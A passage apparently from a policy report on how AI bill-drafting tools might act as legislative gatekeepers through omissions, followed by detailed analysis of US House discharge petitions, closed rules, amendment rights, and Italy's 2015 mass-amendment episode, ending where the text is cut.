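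Members can usually go elsewhere when an AI drafter refuses a request, but an omission gives them no sign that they should. Even a sponsor who routinely asks three systems for drafts may gain little. If each system omits an option 60 percent of the time and their omissions are unrelated, all three will omit it about 22 percent of the time. If they have learned the same tendencies, the figure could be as high as 60 percent. Rival products may also offer little political variety by default. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok's slight lean to the right was not statistically significant. However, *POW* (2025) found that newer models would express a wider range of positions when asked.

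A gatekeeper also needs a preference. Under the definition from Crombez and colleagues, gatekeeping power gives its holder a better outcome, and an omission that nobody wanted has no such holder, even if it changes the law. The evidence points to several possible sources:

- **The training text.** *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that one model's political stances pointed the same way at every stage of training it examined and differed only in strength.
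- **The developer.** Further training changed which climate policies models mentioned, though nobody need have intended that. *AI’s Political Architecture* argues that technology executives effectively decide which way models lean.
- **The operator.** The hidden instructions in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment made 86 percent of the assistant's full sentences support the chosen side.
- **The user.** Models follow the politics of the person asking, so an omission may reflect what the aide seemed to want.

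An investigator with access to the system could separate some of the possible causes of an omission by changing one and holding the others fixed. If the right to sue over a data breach appears in the draft once the operator's instructions are removed, the operator is responsible for its absence. Intent is harder to establish when the cause is training, because developers train models on vast amounts of material without data-breach lawsuits in mind.

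The comparison fails most clearly when it comes to noticing the omission. A bill held in committee has a number, a sponsor and a date of introduction. The sponsor can complain about it, and a reporter can ask the chair why it has not moved. An option that a model never generated leaves no record. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) addresses whether AI wrote a passage, but even a perfect detector would not show what the passage lacks. To find that out, someone has to get a list of options from another source, such as other states' laws, and decide which of them belonged in the bill.

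### Four ways to install an AI drafter

The same model could have much more influence under some rules than under others. The table applies the comparison to four arrangements, the last of which is hypothetical.

| Arrangement | If the system won't write something | Ways around it | Who sets its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional chatbot with rivals | The aide asks elsewhere | Other chatbots, counsel, outside text | The developer and the aide |
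| One tool licensed for a chamber | The aide loses time | Counsel, outside text | The chamber's administrators |
| System run by the executive | The existing rule probably stays | Officials, or a bill if members can introduce one | The executive |
| Every bill must start from an AI draft | The member has no bill | None, unless the rule has an exception | Whoever runs the system |

An optional chatbot has no gatekeeping right, and its influence on any one bill is probably small, but that influence could accumulate across states. If aides in 30 states ask similar questions and get bills that omit a right to sue, the result will look like a consensus among states. Researchers who once mistook shared model legislation for states copying one another could make the same error with AI-drafted bills.

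With a single licensed tool, the operator's position resembles that of the chair in the earlier model whom the floor could overrule at a cost of 10 units. Members who notice an omission will accept it if it bothers them less than the effort of going elsewhere. Minority members would have reason to worry if administrators who answered to the majority wrote the tool's instructions. But a chamber can test a single tool and keep records of how it answers much more easily than if every aide used a different chatbot. The US House has approved several competing products, so it is closer to the first arrangement than to this one.

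An executive system that scans existing rules for possible changes comes closer to preserving the status quo by omission. A rule it never flags will usually stay as it is, because officials have little reason to look at it. What the system is likely to omit depends on its instructions. A system built to cut regulation, as in Virginia, will look for rules to remove and may miss places where a new rule is needed. In the UAE, the Cabinet already controlled which federal laws to propose. Its planned system would also influence which possible changes the Cabinet hears about, but ministers would keep the power to block them.

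An AI drafter could have a true gatekeeping right only if members were required to use its drafts. If members needed 5,000 drafts and the system refused 2 percent of the requests, 100 bills would never be introduced. Minnesota's Revisor has similar control over a bill's form, but its staff have a duty to serve every member, and a member can argue with them. If members could replace the AI's entire draft afterwards, they could request any harmless text and substitute their own, and the requirement would be a formality. If they could not, the system's operator would have more power over bills than a committee chair in the US House does.

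### Cheap drafts as a weapon against gatekeepers

AI drafting may well weaken gatekeepers. A rival proposal that gets a vote can remove an agenda setter's advantage, as in the model by Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman. Writing one used to require staff or a friendly interest group. With AI, a first-term minority member with two aides can now have a full substitute for the majority's bill within an hour, along with a list of suspicious-looking definitions in the majority's text.

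*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) calls drafting perhaps the strongest use of these models in policymaking. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, people whose own writing was weakest gained the most from AI help. It raised readers' ratings of writers' confidence by 18.3 points for those who had seemed unconfident and by 2.6 points for those who had already seemed confident. Models can widen the range of ideas as well as narrow it. Some clauses in *Can AI agents make law?* had no direct counterpart in human law.

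This argument is strongest where drafting the text was the obstacle. A part-time state legislator with no policy staff gains a great deal from a competent draft, even one with omissions, because the alternative may be a lobbyist's model bill or no bill. US House members of any party could already ask nonpartisan counsel for a draft, so AI gives them speed and some policy ideas, and the majority gets the same tools.

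House offices started using Copilot at different times, so researchers could test whether it weakens gatekeepers' control of the agenda. They could compare how many amendments minority and junior members filed, and how many of those reached a vote, before and after their offices started using it. If filings rose but votes did not, Copilot would have solved the members' problem of writing amendments but left the gatekeepers' control intact.

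## Discharge petitions and forced votes

A discharge petition allows 218 members of the US House to take a bill away from a committee and bring it to a vote, even if the chair and the Speaker object. For decades members filed many petitions and completed few, so most people in Washington thought the procedure was unlikely to succeed. In the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, at least nine petitions have reached 218 signatures.

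### From filing to a vote

A House member can file a discharge petition once a bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days. A legislative day is normally a day on which the House meets, so recesses lengthen the wait. The House deliberately made discharge slow and "difficult to accomplish" because it requires no cooperation from committees or party leaders (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

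Members can petition for the bill itself or for a special rule that sets the terms of debate on it. The first ten petitions listed for this Congress by the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, all sought a special rule. The bill's sponsor writes the rule, which goes to the Rules Committee. After seven legislative days, members can petition to remove it from that committee, provided the bill has also had its 30 days in committee.

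This route lets the petition's sponsor choose the base text, a choice the majority's leaders usually make. A 2025 petition on the government's files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein named H.R. 185, a bill "to advance responsible policies". The special rule would have replaced that bill's text with the proposal on the files. With a shell bill like this, the 30-day wait can pass before anyone has written the text that members will vote on.

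Members sign a discharge petition in person, at the front of the chamber, while the House is in session, with "no proxy, no app" (Manríquez 2026, in *Scoop*). Anyone can look up who has signed. Members can withdraw their names until the petition reaches 218 signatures, which gives leaders time to persuade them to do so. The threshold stays at 218 even when seats are vacant.

The petition then waits on a calendar for seven more legislative days. After that, any signer can announce that they will call it up, and the Speaker must schedule it within two legislative days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House*. Members cannot call up a petition in the last six days of a session.

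Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries's petition to extend health-insurance subsidies for three years shows how much these waits can matter. It reached 218 signatures on December 17, 2025. According to the floor record on Legilist, Jeffries called it up on January 7, the House debated his motion for 20 minutes and the special rule for an hour, and it adopted the rule the next day by 224 to 202. The subsidies had expired on December 31, during the wait, so the status quo now favored opponents, and members were voting on whether to restore a benefit instead of extending it.

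### Changes in the threshold and in secrecy

The House adopted its first discharge rule in 1910, during a revolt against Speaker Joseph Cannon. A 1924 version required 150 signatures, and the House raised the threshold to a majority the next year. It lowered the threshold to one-third of the House, or 145, in 1931. In 1935 it restored the majority requirement, which remains in place.

Until 1993, the names of signers stayed secret unless a petition reached the threshold. A member could tell voters that he supported a bill and assure its committee chair that he had not signed. The House then made the lists public. Interest groups can now press members who have not signed, but leaders can also see whom to blame. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the change did not lead to a run of successful petitions for another 30 years.

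### The record before 2025

Counts of petitions differ in the years they cover and in what they treat as success.

| Source | Period | Filed | Reached the threshold | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deschler's Precedents* | 1933–1980 | 411 | Not used here | 2 |
| Congressional Research Service | 1931–2002 | 563 | 47 | 2 |
| Axios | 1935–2025 | 676 | 44 | 7 |

The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Deschler's Precedents*, an official collection of House precedents, counts only bills that became law through the complete discharge procedure. Axios' *Congress rebuilds this rare "Hail Mary" tactic into a major new weapon* (2025) appears to include laws that Congress passed after leaders gave way to a petition. The Axios article counts fewer petitions that reached the threshold than the Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House* does, even though it covers more recent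 years. This is probably partly because it leaves out the early 1930s, when a petition needed only 145 signatures.

By any of these counts, a discharge petition was very unlikely to produce a law. About one in 12 of those filed between 1931 and 2002 reached the signature threshold. The House voted to discharge 26 measures and passed 19 of them.

But the same Congressional Research Service study found that another 42 of the measures, or alternatives on the same subjects, reached the floor by other routes. Leaders or committees were often responding to the petition. If all 42 were responses, petitions brought more measures to the floor indirectly than directly. But some would have come up anyway, and the study doesn't estimate how many.

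The waiting periods make it easy for the Rules Committee to respond while a petition sits on the calendar by reporting its own special rule on terms that leaders prefer. The sponsor gets a vote, and the leaders keep control of the text and the timing. No count includes the bills that chairs release, as in the earlier model, because they expect a petition.

Many members also avoid petitions that would help them. Jackman (2016) argues that the discharge rule burdens the members who use it, as well as the leaders they go around, so even supporters of a bill may be reluctant to start a petition. The same burden let the chair in the earlier model protect part of his block-out zone. Members who sign a petition that fails can lose their leaders' goodwill and gain nothing.

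### The petitions of 2025 and 2026

The table lists the petitions known to have reached 218 signatures by December 5, 2026, in the order they reached that threshold. The petition numbers are the Clerk's and follow the order of filing.

| Petition | Reached 218 | Passed the House | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Proxy voting for new parents | March 2025 | No | Sponsor made a deal with the Speaker |
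| 9: Epstein files | November 2025 | November 2025, 427–1 | Became law |
| 6: Federal workers' bargaining rights | November 2025 | December 2025 | Not law by mid-June 2026 |
| 10: Health-insurance subsidies | December 17, 2025 | January 2026 | Not law by mid-June 2026 |
| 15: Protected status for Haitian migrants | March 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | Not law by mid-June 2026 |
| 8: Ukraine aid and Russia sanctions | By May 2026 | June 4, 2026 | Not law by mid-June 2026 |
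| 19: Faster union contracts | May 20, 2026 | June 9, 2026, 230–191 | Not law by mid-June 2026 |
| 22: Major Richard Star Act (veterans' benefits) | September 15, 2026 | November 12, 2026, 392–18 | In the Senate |
| 27: Second Epstein files bill | November 11, 2026 | December 1, 2026, 419–4 | In the Senate |

Nine petitions reached 218 signatures, the House passed eight of the measures, and one has become law. The Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* (2026) counted eight petitions at 218 by June 13. Only seven that had reached 218 by that date can be identified, and Exiled Policy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam* lists the same seven. The Examiner's count of six measures passed by the House matches the table, though.

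Members had filed at least 27 petitions by August 31, 2026, and about a third of them have forced leaders to act, roughly four times the rate from 1931 to 2002. Members are also filing more petitions. Wolfensberger counted 169 from 2001 to 2025, an average of 13 per Congress.

The share that becomes law has changed much less. In the previous Congress, members filed 20 petitions and only two reached 218 signatures, but President Biden signed both bills into law. One gave tax relief to disaster victims, and the other ended certain reductions in Social Security benefits. Most of the recent petitions challenge President Trump's policies or priorities, and a bill that gets past the Speaker must still pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The first Epstein bill became law after Trump dropped his opposition.

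Many petitions still fail. In early September, a petition to protect some undocumented immigrants from deportation had 217 signatures, including those of every Democrat and three Republicans, but a petition has no formal effect until it reaches 218.

### How leaders delayed and defused them

Compromise is one way House leaders have answered these petitions. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, dropped her petition to let new parents vote by proxy after Speaker Mike Johnson agreed to revive vote pairing instead. In vote pairing, a member who is present agrees not to vote, to offset the absence of a colleague on the other side.

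On the Epstein files, House leaders stopped resisting but took control of the procedure by bringing up a separate bill under suspension of the rules, a fast route that requires a two-thirds vote. Exiled Policy reports hearing that leaders wanted to deny a legislative win to Thomas Massie, the Kentucky Republican who led the petition. They used suspension again for his second bill, which lets survivors, members of Congress and state attorneys general sue over withheld records, according to ABC News' *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill* (2026).

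The Star Act met more resistance. It would let about 59,000 veterans with combat injuries collect full military retirement pay along with disability benefits. Democrats launched their petition in May 2026. Weeks later, Republicans proposed a rival bill that included the same benefit but paid for it by cutting other veterans' benefits for tinnitus and sleep apnea (Roll Call, *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition*, 2026).

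The petition reached 218 signatures on September 15, the day before the House was due to leave until after the midterm elections. The forced vote came 58 days later. In the same week, the House passed the rival bill, a package of more than 60 provisions (Oliverio, 2026, *House passes sweeping veterans benefits bill with polarizing tactic*). Senators now have two House-passed versions, and the petition does not affect which one they take up, if either.

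Leaders can also disable some procedures for forcing votes. The National Emergencies Act lets members force a vote on ending an emergency declared by the president. Exiled Policy describes how House leaders used special rules to block these votes for parts of this Congress, and eventually for the rest of it. Johnson told Axios that discharge petitions had become "too common" and that he would consider making them harder to complete. A new House adopts its own rules in January 2027, so a majority could raise the signature threshold then.

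### Signing a petition and voting for the bill

Far more members vote for these bills than sign the petitions. The faster-contracts bill had 17 Republican cosponsors, but Rep. Norcross's office counted only seven Republicans among the petition's signers. At least ten Republicans therefore cosponsored the bill without signing the petition to force a vote on it. Twenty Republicans voted for the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *20 Republicans buck leadership to pass labor regulations bill* (2026).

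The discharge petition for the Star Act had 218 signatures, and 392 members voted for the bill. Many of the other 174 probably supported it but would not defy their leaders by signing. Others may have preferred that it never come up, then found it hard to vote against injured veterans in public. The vote alone can't distinguish these groups, but it shows that a bill can have overwhelming support on the floor after years without a vote.

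Roll rates include only some of these defeats. The faster-contracts bill counts as a roll of the majority party because it passed even though most Republicans voted against it. The Star Act and the Epstein bills do not count, because most Republicans voted for them, although the leaders had lost control of the agenda each time.

Republican leaders have tried to discourage members from signing discharge petitions. "Nobody should ever sign a discharge petition if you're in the majority," the Rules Committee's chair, Virginia Foxx, told the Washington Examiner. She also wanted some Republicans in competitive districts to return campaign money, according to Exiled Policy. Massie lost his primary to a candidate backed by Trump, though his disputes with the president extended beyond one petition.

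Members who are leaving the House have less to fear from signing a discharge petition. ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) reported that only four Republicans signed the second Epstein petition and that none of them will be in the next House. All 214 Democrats signed it.

### How much the narrow majority explains

A small majority makes it much easier to reach 218. If every seat is filled, the majority party holds M of the 435 seats and the whole minority signs, a petition needs this many signatures from the majority:

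218 − (435 − M) = M − 217

From 2001 to 2020 the average majority was 237 members, so a discharge petition signed by the whole minority needed 20 members of the majority to reach 218 signatures. With a majority of 221, it needs four. In September 2026 the House had 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, one independent and two vacancies, according to the party totals on the Office of the Clerk's *Discharge Petition No. 9* (2025), so a petition signed by every Democrat needed four more signatures.

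The seven Republicans who signed the discharge petition for faster contracts would have been far too few if the majority had been of average size. Even if all 20 who later voted for the bill had signed, they would barely have been enough.

But some small majorities have kept control. Democrats started 2021 with 222 seats, and no petition reached 218 signatures in the following two years. A petition can also succeed against a larger majority. In 2015 Republicans held 247 seats, and a petition to reauthorize the Export-Import Bank, the government's export credit agency, needed signatures from at least 30 Republicans. It succeeded, and Congress later renewed the bank as part of a highway bill.

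A petition also needs a minority that stays united and a few majority members with a reason to defy their leaders. Exiled Policy counted 25 Republicans in competitive or potentially competitive districts. The most frequent signers tend to come from such districts. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Mike Lawler of New York had each signed eight petitions by June. Leaders tightly restrict amendments, so these members can seldom use them to distinguish themselves. Earlier successes may have encouraged later ones, since members are more willing to take a risk on a procedure they have seen work.

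*Party power in the U.S. house*, a thesis on discharge petitions, uses them to compare two theories. Under cartel theory, the majority should keep unwelcome bills off the floor fairly consistently. Conditional party government theory predicts that its ability to do so varies with how united the party is and how far its positions are from the other party's. The recent petitions fit the second theory better, but they didn't require a deeply divided majority, since four to seven defectors are only 2 or 3 percent of House Republicans. The narrow majority is probably the main reason so few defectors were enough, and the leaders' refusal to schedule popular bills gave them a motive.

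### A petition for a missing option

A discharge petition brings an existing text out of committee, so it cannot add a right to sue to an AI-drafted data-breach bill that lacks one. Members who noticed the gap could write their own bill, wait 30 legislative days and petition to discharge it, but the AI-drafted bill might become law first. Even the relatively quick petition for faster contracts took 50 days from filing to House passage.

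A closer equivalent would let a fixed number of members demand a vote on an option that a bill leaves out. The members would describe the option in a sentence or two, such as "customers may sue a company that fails to tell them about a breach." Human counsel, or an AI system other than the one that wrote the bill, would turn this description into legal text within a few days. The chamber would vote on the bill with and without the option before final passage.

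The US House could fit this into its existing procedures. A special rule brought to the floor by discharge petition can cover only one bill, but Congressional Research Service (2018) refers to a "queen-of-the-hill" rule. Under that rule, members vote on several complete versions of the same bill, and the version with the most votes wins.

The threshold should be well below 218, because a majority willing to defy the leaders can already get the option by rejecting their special rule. A low threshold would produce too many votes unless each member could sign only one request per bill. The table assumes that limit and 20 minutes of debate per request.

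| Signatures needed | Most requests possible on one bill | Most floor time added |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (5% of the House) | 19 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 44 (10%) | 9 | 3 hours |
| 145 (one-third) | 3 | 1 hour |
| 218 (a majority) | 1 | 20 minutes |

With a threshold of 145 members, a minority party of 214 could force one vote per bill, and any group smaller than 145 would need help to force one. With a threshold of 44, the same party could force four votes, and determined factions within either party could also force votes. A threshold near 44 seems more useful for finding omissions, because few members usually know a subject well enough to notice one. A chamber could save time by reserving the procedure for major bills.

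Drafting would take less time than debate. If each option took counsel four hours, nine would take one lawyer 36 hours, or about a week. Members of the US House can already ask counsel for this text, so the new right would mainly guarantee them a vote on it. It would add more in a legislature that required every bill to start from an AI draft, because members there might have no other way to get the option written.

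The choice of drafter would matter less than it does for a first draft. Two AI systems asked for a data-breach bill may well both omit a right to sue, but either should be able to write one on request. The drafter could still write a weak version, such as one that caps damages at a dollar, so the signers should choose the drafter and approve the text.

Such a rule would be easy to abuse. Opponents could call anything a bill leaves out a missing option and use the vote to embarrass the other party. They could also add a popular clause that they expect the Senate or the president to reject, hoping to sink the whole bill. Limiting requests to the bill's subject would exclude the most distant proposals but would not prevent either tactic. An AI system can list hundreds of plausible omissions in minutes. The main limit would be the signature requirement, because each member could sign only one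 request and would have to choose which.

Leaders would also find ways around the rule. They could offer a milder version of the option first, much as they answered the Star Act with a package of their own. And if the rule covered only bills written with AI, sponsors would have a reason to hide their use of it. The rule would work better if it covered every bill.

The more serious problem is that somebody has to notice the omission before anyone can force a vote on it. Supporters of the Star Act, by contrast, had known for years what they wanted a vote on.

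Only one signer has to spot the gap, because that member can explain it to the other 43. Suppose each office that reads a bill closely has a 2 percent chance of noticing a particular omission, independently of the others. If 100 offices read it, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. If only ten do, it is about 18 percent. The procedure would therefore work best on prominent bills, and worst on long technical ones where omissions are easiest to miss. The chances would be lower still if the offices all relied on similar AI systems to read the bill.

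The rule could have an indirect effect, as discharge petitions do. An operator who expected members to force a vote on lawsuits might tell the AI drafter to include the option from the start, or at least mention it to the aide. That pressure would apply only to options whose absence the operator expected somebody to notice.

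## Amendment rights for the minority

A discharge petition forces a vote on a different bill, whereas an amendment changes the bill already before the House. If the data-breach bill reaches the floor without a right for customers to sue, one member can propose a sentence that adds it, without collecting 218 signatures or waiting 30 legislative days. A majority of those voting can put it in the text the same afternoon. But the member needs a bill to amend, so the right to amend doesn't help while a chair keeps the subject in committee.

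Members who cannot amend a bill may turn to a petition instead. In December 2025, House leaders brought up a Republican health-care bill under a closed rule. Four Republicans signed the Democrats' petition on health-insurance subsidies only after the Rules Committee had blocked every Republican amendment on the subject, according to *How Donald Trump Stole Congress* (2025), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. Republican Nancy Mace of South Carolina also blamed her party's leaders, saying she understood that they had promised members votes on amendments and then allowed none.

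### How often members can amend a bill

The House last used a fully open rule in 2014, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members’ Power to Change Bills* (2026), which analyzed special rules since 2011. In 2025 the Rules Committee barred all floor amendments on about 84 percent of the measures it sent to the floor. It issued 95 closed rules that year, compared with a record 115 in the previous two-year Congress.

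| Period | Speaker | Share of submitted amendments that the committee blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2018 | Boehner, then Ryan | 58% |
| 2019–2022 | Pelosi | 54% |
| 2023–2024 | McCarthy, then Johnson | 68% |
| 2025 | Johnson | 80% |

The longer trend is less steady than it appears in the table. A 2015 article that Kosar co-wrote for the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that members proposed 7,250 amendments under structured rules between 2005 and 2010, and that only a third reached the floor. Each party controlled the House for part of that period. Roll Call's *Time to Strike a Fair Balance on Floor Amendments* (2014) reports that the minority's opportunities to offer amendments have shrunk since the early 1990s, whichever party was in charge.

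Members also submit far more amendments than they used to, partly because the committee switched from paper to digital filing during the pandemic. The total rose from about 2,000 in 2011–2012 to more than 8,600 in 2023–2024. If the committee blocked 68 percent of the later total, it still let through about 2,750, more than members submitted in all of 2011–2012. In that earlier Congress, however, open rules also let members offer amendments without submitting them first. The number of amendments reaching the floor may therefore not have fallen, even though each one's chance of getting there has.

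Counts of closed rules can mislead too. In 2018 a spokeswoman for the Rules Committee's chairman said that 16 of that Congress's closed rules were for measures to cancel regulations, which leave little to amend, and 12 were for bills to which nobody had submitted an amendment (Roll Call, *House Republicans break record for closed rules in single Congress*, 2018). But members have little reason to submit amendments if leaders don't ask for them. In 2025 the committee did not call for amendments on 85 percent of the measures it considered, according to the Democrats' report.

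The same report found that under Speaker Johnson the committee blocked 89 percent of Democratic amendments, 54 percent of Republican ones and 64 percent of those with sponsors from both parties. The report is partisan, but its count of closed rules matches Bloomberg Government's.

Majority members have a remedy that the minority lacks, because a few of them can defeat a special rule by voting with the minority. Before June 2023, the House had not defeated a rule in more than 20 years, but it defeated nine between then and July 2025. On June 30, 2026, it rejected a rule for the 2027 defense bill and several other measures by 198 to 224, according to Roll Call's *Recess to start early in House after GOP frustration boils over* (2026). Fourteen Republicans voted no, including the majority leader, who did so only to be able to bring the rule back. Most of the others were angry about stalled bills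 on voter identification and immigration. Tim Burchett of Tennessee also complained that leaders had refused a vote on an amendment to release government records on UFOs.

### The motion to recommit

For decades the minority had one chance to amend a bill even when a special rule barred other amendments. Just before final passage, it could move to recommit the bill to committee with instructions. In practice, the House then voted immediately on an amendment. Republicans used the motion in February 2019 on a bill to expand background checks for gun buyers. Their amendment required officials to notify immigration authorities when someone in the country illegally tried to buy a gun. The amendment passed because 26 Democrats voted for it. The bill later died in the Senate.

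The Democratic majority removed the instructions from the motion to recommit in January 2021, and Republicans did not restore them when they took over two years later. The motion can now only send a bill back to committee. A member who wants customers to be able to sue could use it to ask the House to stop the data-breach bill, but not to add that right and then pass the bill. The House Rules Committee's July 2026 rule for the defense bill and five other measures allowed this weaker motion on all but one, a budget resolution.

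### Do these amendments change policy?

From 1953 to 2016 the House majority was hardly ever rolled on final passage, but for most of that time it was rolled on roughly one amendment vote in ten. These defeats are puzzling if leaders can keep unwelcome amendments off the floor.

Magleby, Monroe and Robinson use a 2009 vote on abortion as an example of an amendment roll, in which an amendment passes even though most of a party's members vote against it. Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, wanted to keep federal subsidies in President Obama's health care bill from paying for insurance that covered abortion. His amendment passed by 240 to 194 with the votes of 176 Republicans and 64 Democrats, while most Democrats voted against it.

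Democratic leaders allowed the vote because they needed Stupak's allies to pass the bill, which the House then approved by 220 to 215. Only 39 Democrats opposed the bill, so at least 25 of the 64 who backed the amendment must also have voted for the bill, which would have failed if three of them had switched. Republicans supplied nearly three-quarters of the votes for the amendment, but the dissenting Democrats had the leverage. By voting for the amendment, Republicans may have saved a bill that all but one of them opposed. The amendment never became law, because Congress eventually passed the Senate's version of the bill, which had different abortion provisions.

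The minority does better on amendments when the majority is unsure of its own votes. Party leaders sometimes take a whip count, a private poll of how their members plan to vote, on bills they want to pass but might lose. Between 1955 and 2002, they did this for about a fifth of the House bills that had a floor vote on an amendment. With other factors held constant, the majority had a 40 percent chance of being rolled on at least one amendment to those bills, compared with 23 percent for the rest. Bills that worry leaders may attract more amendments, which would account for some of the gap.

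Many amendments get a vote and lose. In 2003 the Republican majority needed every vote it could get for a bill on preschool programs for poor children. It allowed Democrats to offer two amendments that would have removed the bill's most disputed parts. The amendments failed by 199 to 231 and 200 to 229, and the bill passed by 217 to 216. Democrats did not change the bill, but they put nearly every Republican on record about two unpopular provisions.

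Such votes can be the only purpose of an amendment. In the Senate, where members are freer to offer amendments, Kosar and his co-author found that most minority amendments to landmark laws fail and that senators generally know this in advance. One such amendment would have barred health-insurance subsidies for plans that covered Viagra for child molesters, and Republicans later used the vote in campaign advertisements.

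A count of successful amendments leaves out any changes that leaders make to a bill to avoid a damaging vote. In the model by Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman, the majority moves its proposal to the floor median because the minority could amend it, so no amendment needs to pass. We expect that effect to weaken as closed rules become routine, but we cannot tell from voting records alone how large it was originally.

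### Amending the defense bill

House members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal 2025, by Burke's count, and the House agreed to 338. The rule put 350 in order, according to the Congressional Record (2024). If the two sources counted the same way, only about a dozen of the amendments that the Rules Committee allowed failed or never came up, so the committee's choice of amendments mattered far more than the floor votes.

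Debating 350 amendments for ten minutes each would take more than 58 hours, so leaders combine them. Under the July 2026 rule for the fiscal 2027 bill, the chair of the Armed Services Committee could put any number of the permitted amendments into a package, with no separate votes on the amendments in it. Each package would get 40 minutes of debate, an average of 48 seconds per amendment in a package of 50.

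Deadlines do not seem to constrain everyone equally under the same rule. The first five amendments on its list are all marked late, and all are from Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who sits on the Rules Committee. The rule also put a new base text in place without a separate vote, and required the clerk to add the whole of another bill, S. 1383, to the end of the defense bill after the House had passed it. The majority can therefore make large changes without offering a floor amendment.

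Amendments that pass the House do not necessarily become law. Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) lists the House bill, H.R. 8070, separately from the final text, which Congress negotiated and passed as part of H.R. 5009. A researcher would have to check the final text for each of the 338 amendments to find out how many changed the law.

### Italy's 82 million amendments

In September 2015, Roberto Calderoli, an Italian senator from the opposition Northern League, filed 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform proposed by Prime Minister Matteo Renzi's government. The reform would have ended the Senate's equal standing with the Chamber of Deputies. The rules set no limit on the number of amendments, and a program generated Calderoli's by changing a letter or a full stop in the same sentence, according to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015).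 He submitted 200 on paper and the rest on DVD.

The rules called for each amendment to be printed on its own sheet, which an Italian news agency estimated would take 412 tonnes of paper. Calderoli's party then withdrew about 11 million amendments during talks over the schedule. The Senate's staff numbered and sorted the remaining 72 million or so, so the chamber could not reject them on the ground that the texts could not be made available.

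On September 29 the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, ruled the amendments "irricevibili", meaning that the Senate would not receive them. Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2015), the official record of the debate, gives his reasoning. The Senate's rules required him to judge whether amendments were admissible, and he had to do so within the timetable senators had approved. His office had calculated that assessing the original total, which he gave as 85 million, would take about 17 years, which is roughly six seconds per amendment, working day and night.

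Senators objected that Grasso's ruling set no numerical limit. Vito Crimi of the Five Star Movement warned that a future president with one day available could reject 1,000 amendments, or 100 with only a few hours. Loredana De Petris, from a small left-wing party, said that unless Grasso meant to set the maximum at 82 million, he had given the chair new discretion. Grasso replied that the Five Star Movement had reasonably filed 117, and that the difference between 117 and 85 million was clear. Luigi Zanda, who led the governing party's senators, supported him but wanted to require a handwritten signature on every amendment.

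Even then, about 383,500 amendments remained, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, because Grasso kept those that senators had already submitted in committee. The next day, senators fought over a majority amendment that rewrote the bill's first article. If it passed, other amendments to that article would fall automatically. Italians call this device a kangaroo because it lets the chamber jump over the amendments in between. It could cancel 19 secret votes that the government might have lost. The Senate adopted the amendment and passed the whole reform on October 13. Voters rejected the reform in a referendum the following year.

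Calderoli delayed the Senate for days at most, and the majority responded by cutting off votes on other senators' amendments. His many amendments may have hurt other opponents of the reform more than they hurt the government.

### Why AI amendments would be harder to reject

Nobody needed to read Calderoli's amendments to see that they were obstruction. A language model could write 5,000 amendments that each made a real change, such as a different deadline or a narrower exemption, and included a paragraph explaining why. The Senate's president would then have to read them to find the serious ones. Zanda's handwritten signatures would not help much, since a senator could sign 5,000 amendments in about seven hours at five seconds each.

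Italy's Chamber of Deputies now has its own AI tool for drafting amendments, and US House staff can use chatbots, but the US House has not yet had a flood of amendments. Submissions to the Rules Committee slowed in 2025 after surging over the previous few Congresses, according to Bloomberg Government. Closed rules may have discouraged members from filing, so we can't infer from the slowdown how many amendments they would write if they expected votes.

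### Access, time and a counter-draft

Giving the minority the same AI tool as the majority would be a start, but it would help less if the majority's staff could give the tool the new base text on Monday and the minority first saw it on Thursday. The minority's requests to the tool would also need to stay private, because administrators who answer to the majority could otherwise read them and learn which amendments were coming.

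Time to read a bill is harder to secure. The House's standing rules call for members to have a bill's text for 72 hours before they vote, but a special rule can waive this. The July 2026 rule waived any objection on these grounds to considering its six measures.

Even the full 72 hours may not be enough to check a long bill. The 2025 defense bill ran to 1,484 pages when it passed the House. If an aide needs six minutes to check a page, the whole bill would take 148 hours, and one aide working 12 hours a day could check about a quarter of it in three days. The minority's committee staff could divide the work, but a member with two aides and other bills to follow could not cover the whole bill. A formal right to amend does little to help that member fix clauses her office hasn't found.

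An AI system could compare two versions of a bill in minutes and list every changed definition. Someone would still have to decide, before the amendment deadline, which changes mattered and what to propose instead. Leaders can make that work useless by replacing the base text after the deadline.

Amendments to single clauses may also be too narrow. Suppose the rule lets a member amend the data-breach bill to add a right to sue but not to change its definitions. If "customer" still means someone who has paid in the past year, 8 million of the 10 million account holders in the earlier example could not sue. To fix the bill, the member would need to rewrite several connected provisions at once.

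The minority could instead have the right to offer one counter-draft per bill, a complete alternative text that the House would vote on before final passage. This would add only one vote per bill. A legislature can guarantee both sides equal help with drafting, although it cannot easily guarantee drafts of equal quality. Each side would get the same AI system, the same source material, and the same number of hours from legislative counsel, whose lawyers already have more work than they can easily handle.

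The order of voting would affect whether a minority counter-draft succeeds. Strand and Lang, writing for the Congressional Institute, describe a "King of the Hill" procedure in which members vote on several complete substitutes and the last one to pass wins, even if an earlier one got more votes. The majority's preferred text usually comes last. If the minority's counter-draft passed by 230 to 205 and the majority's then passed by 220 to 215, the majority's would become the bill. A counter-draft would be safer under the queen-of-the-hill rule, under which the text with the most votes wins.

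### Limiting the number of amendments

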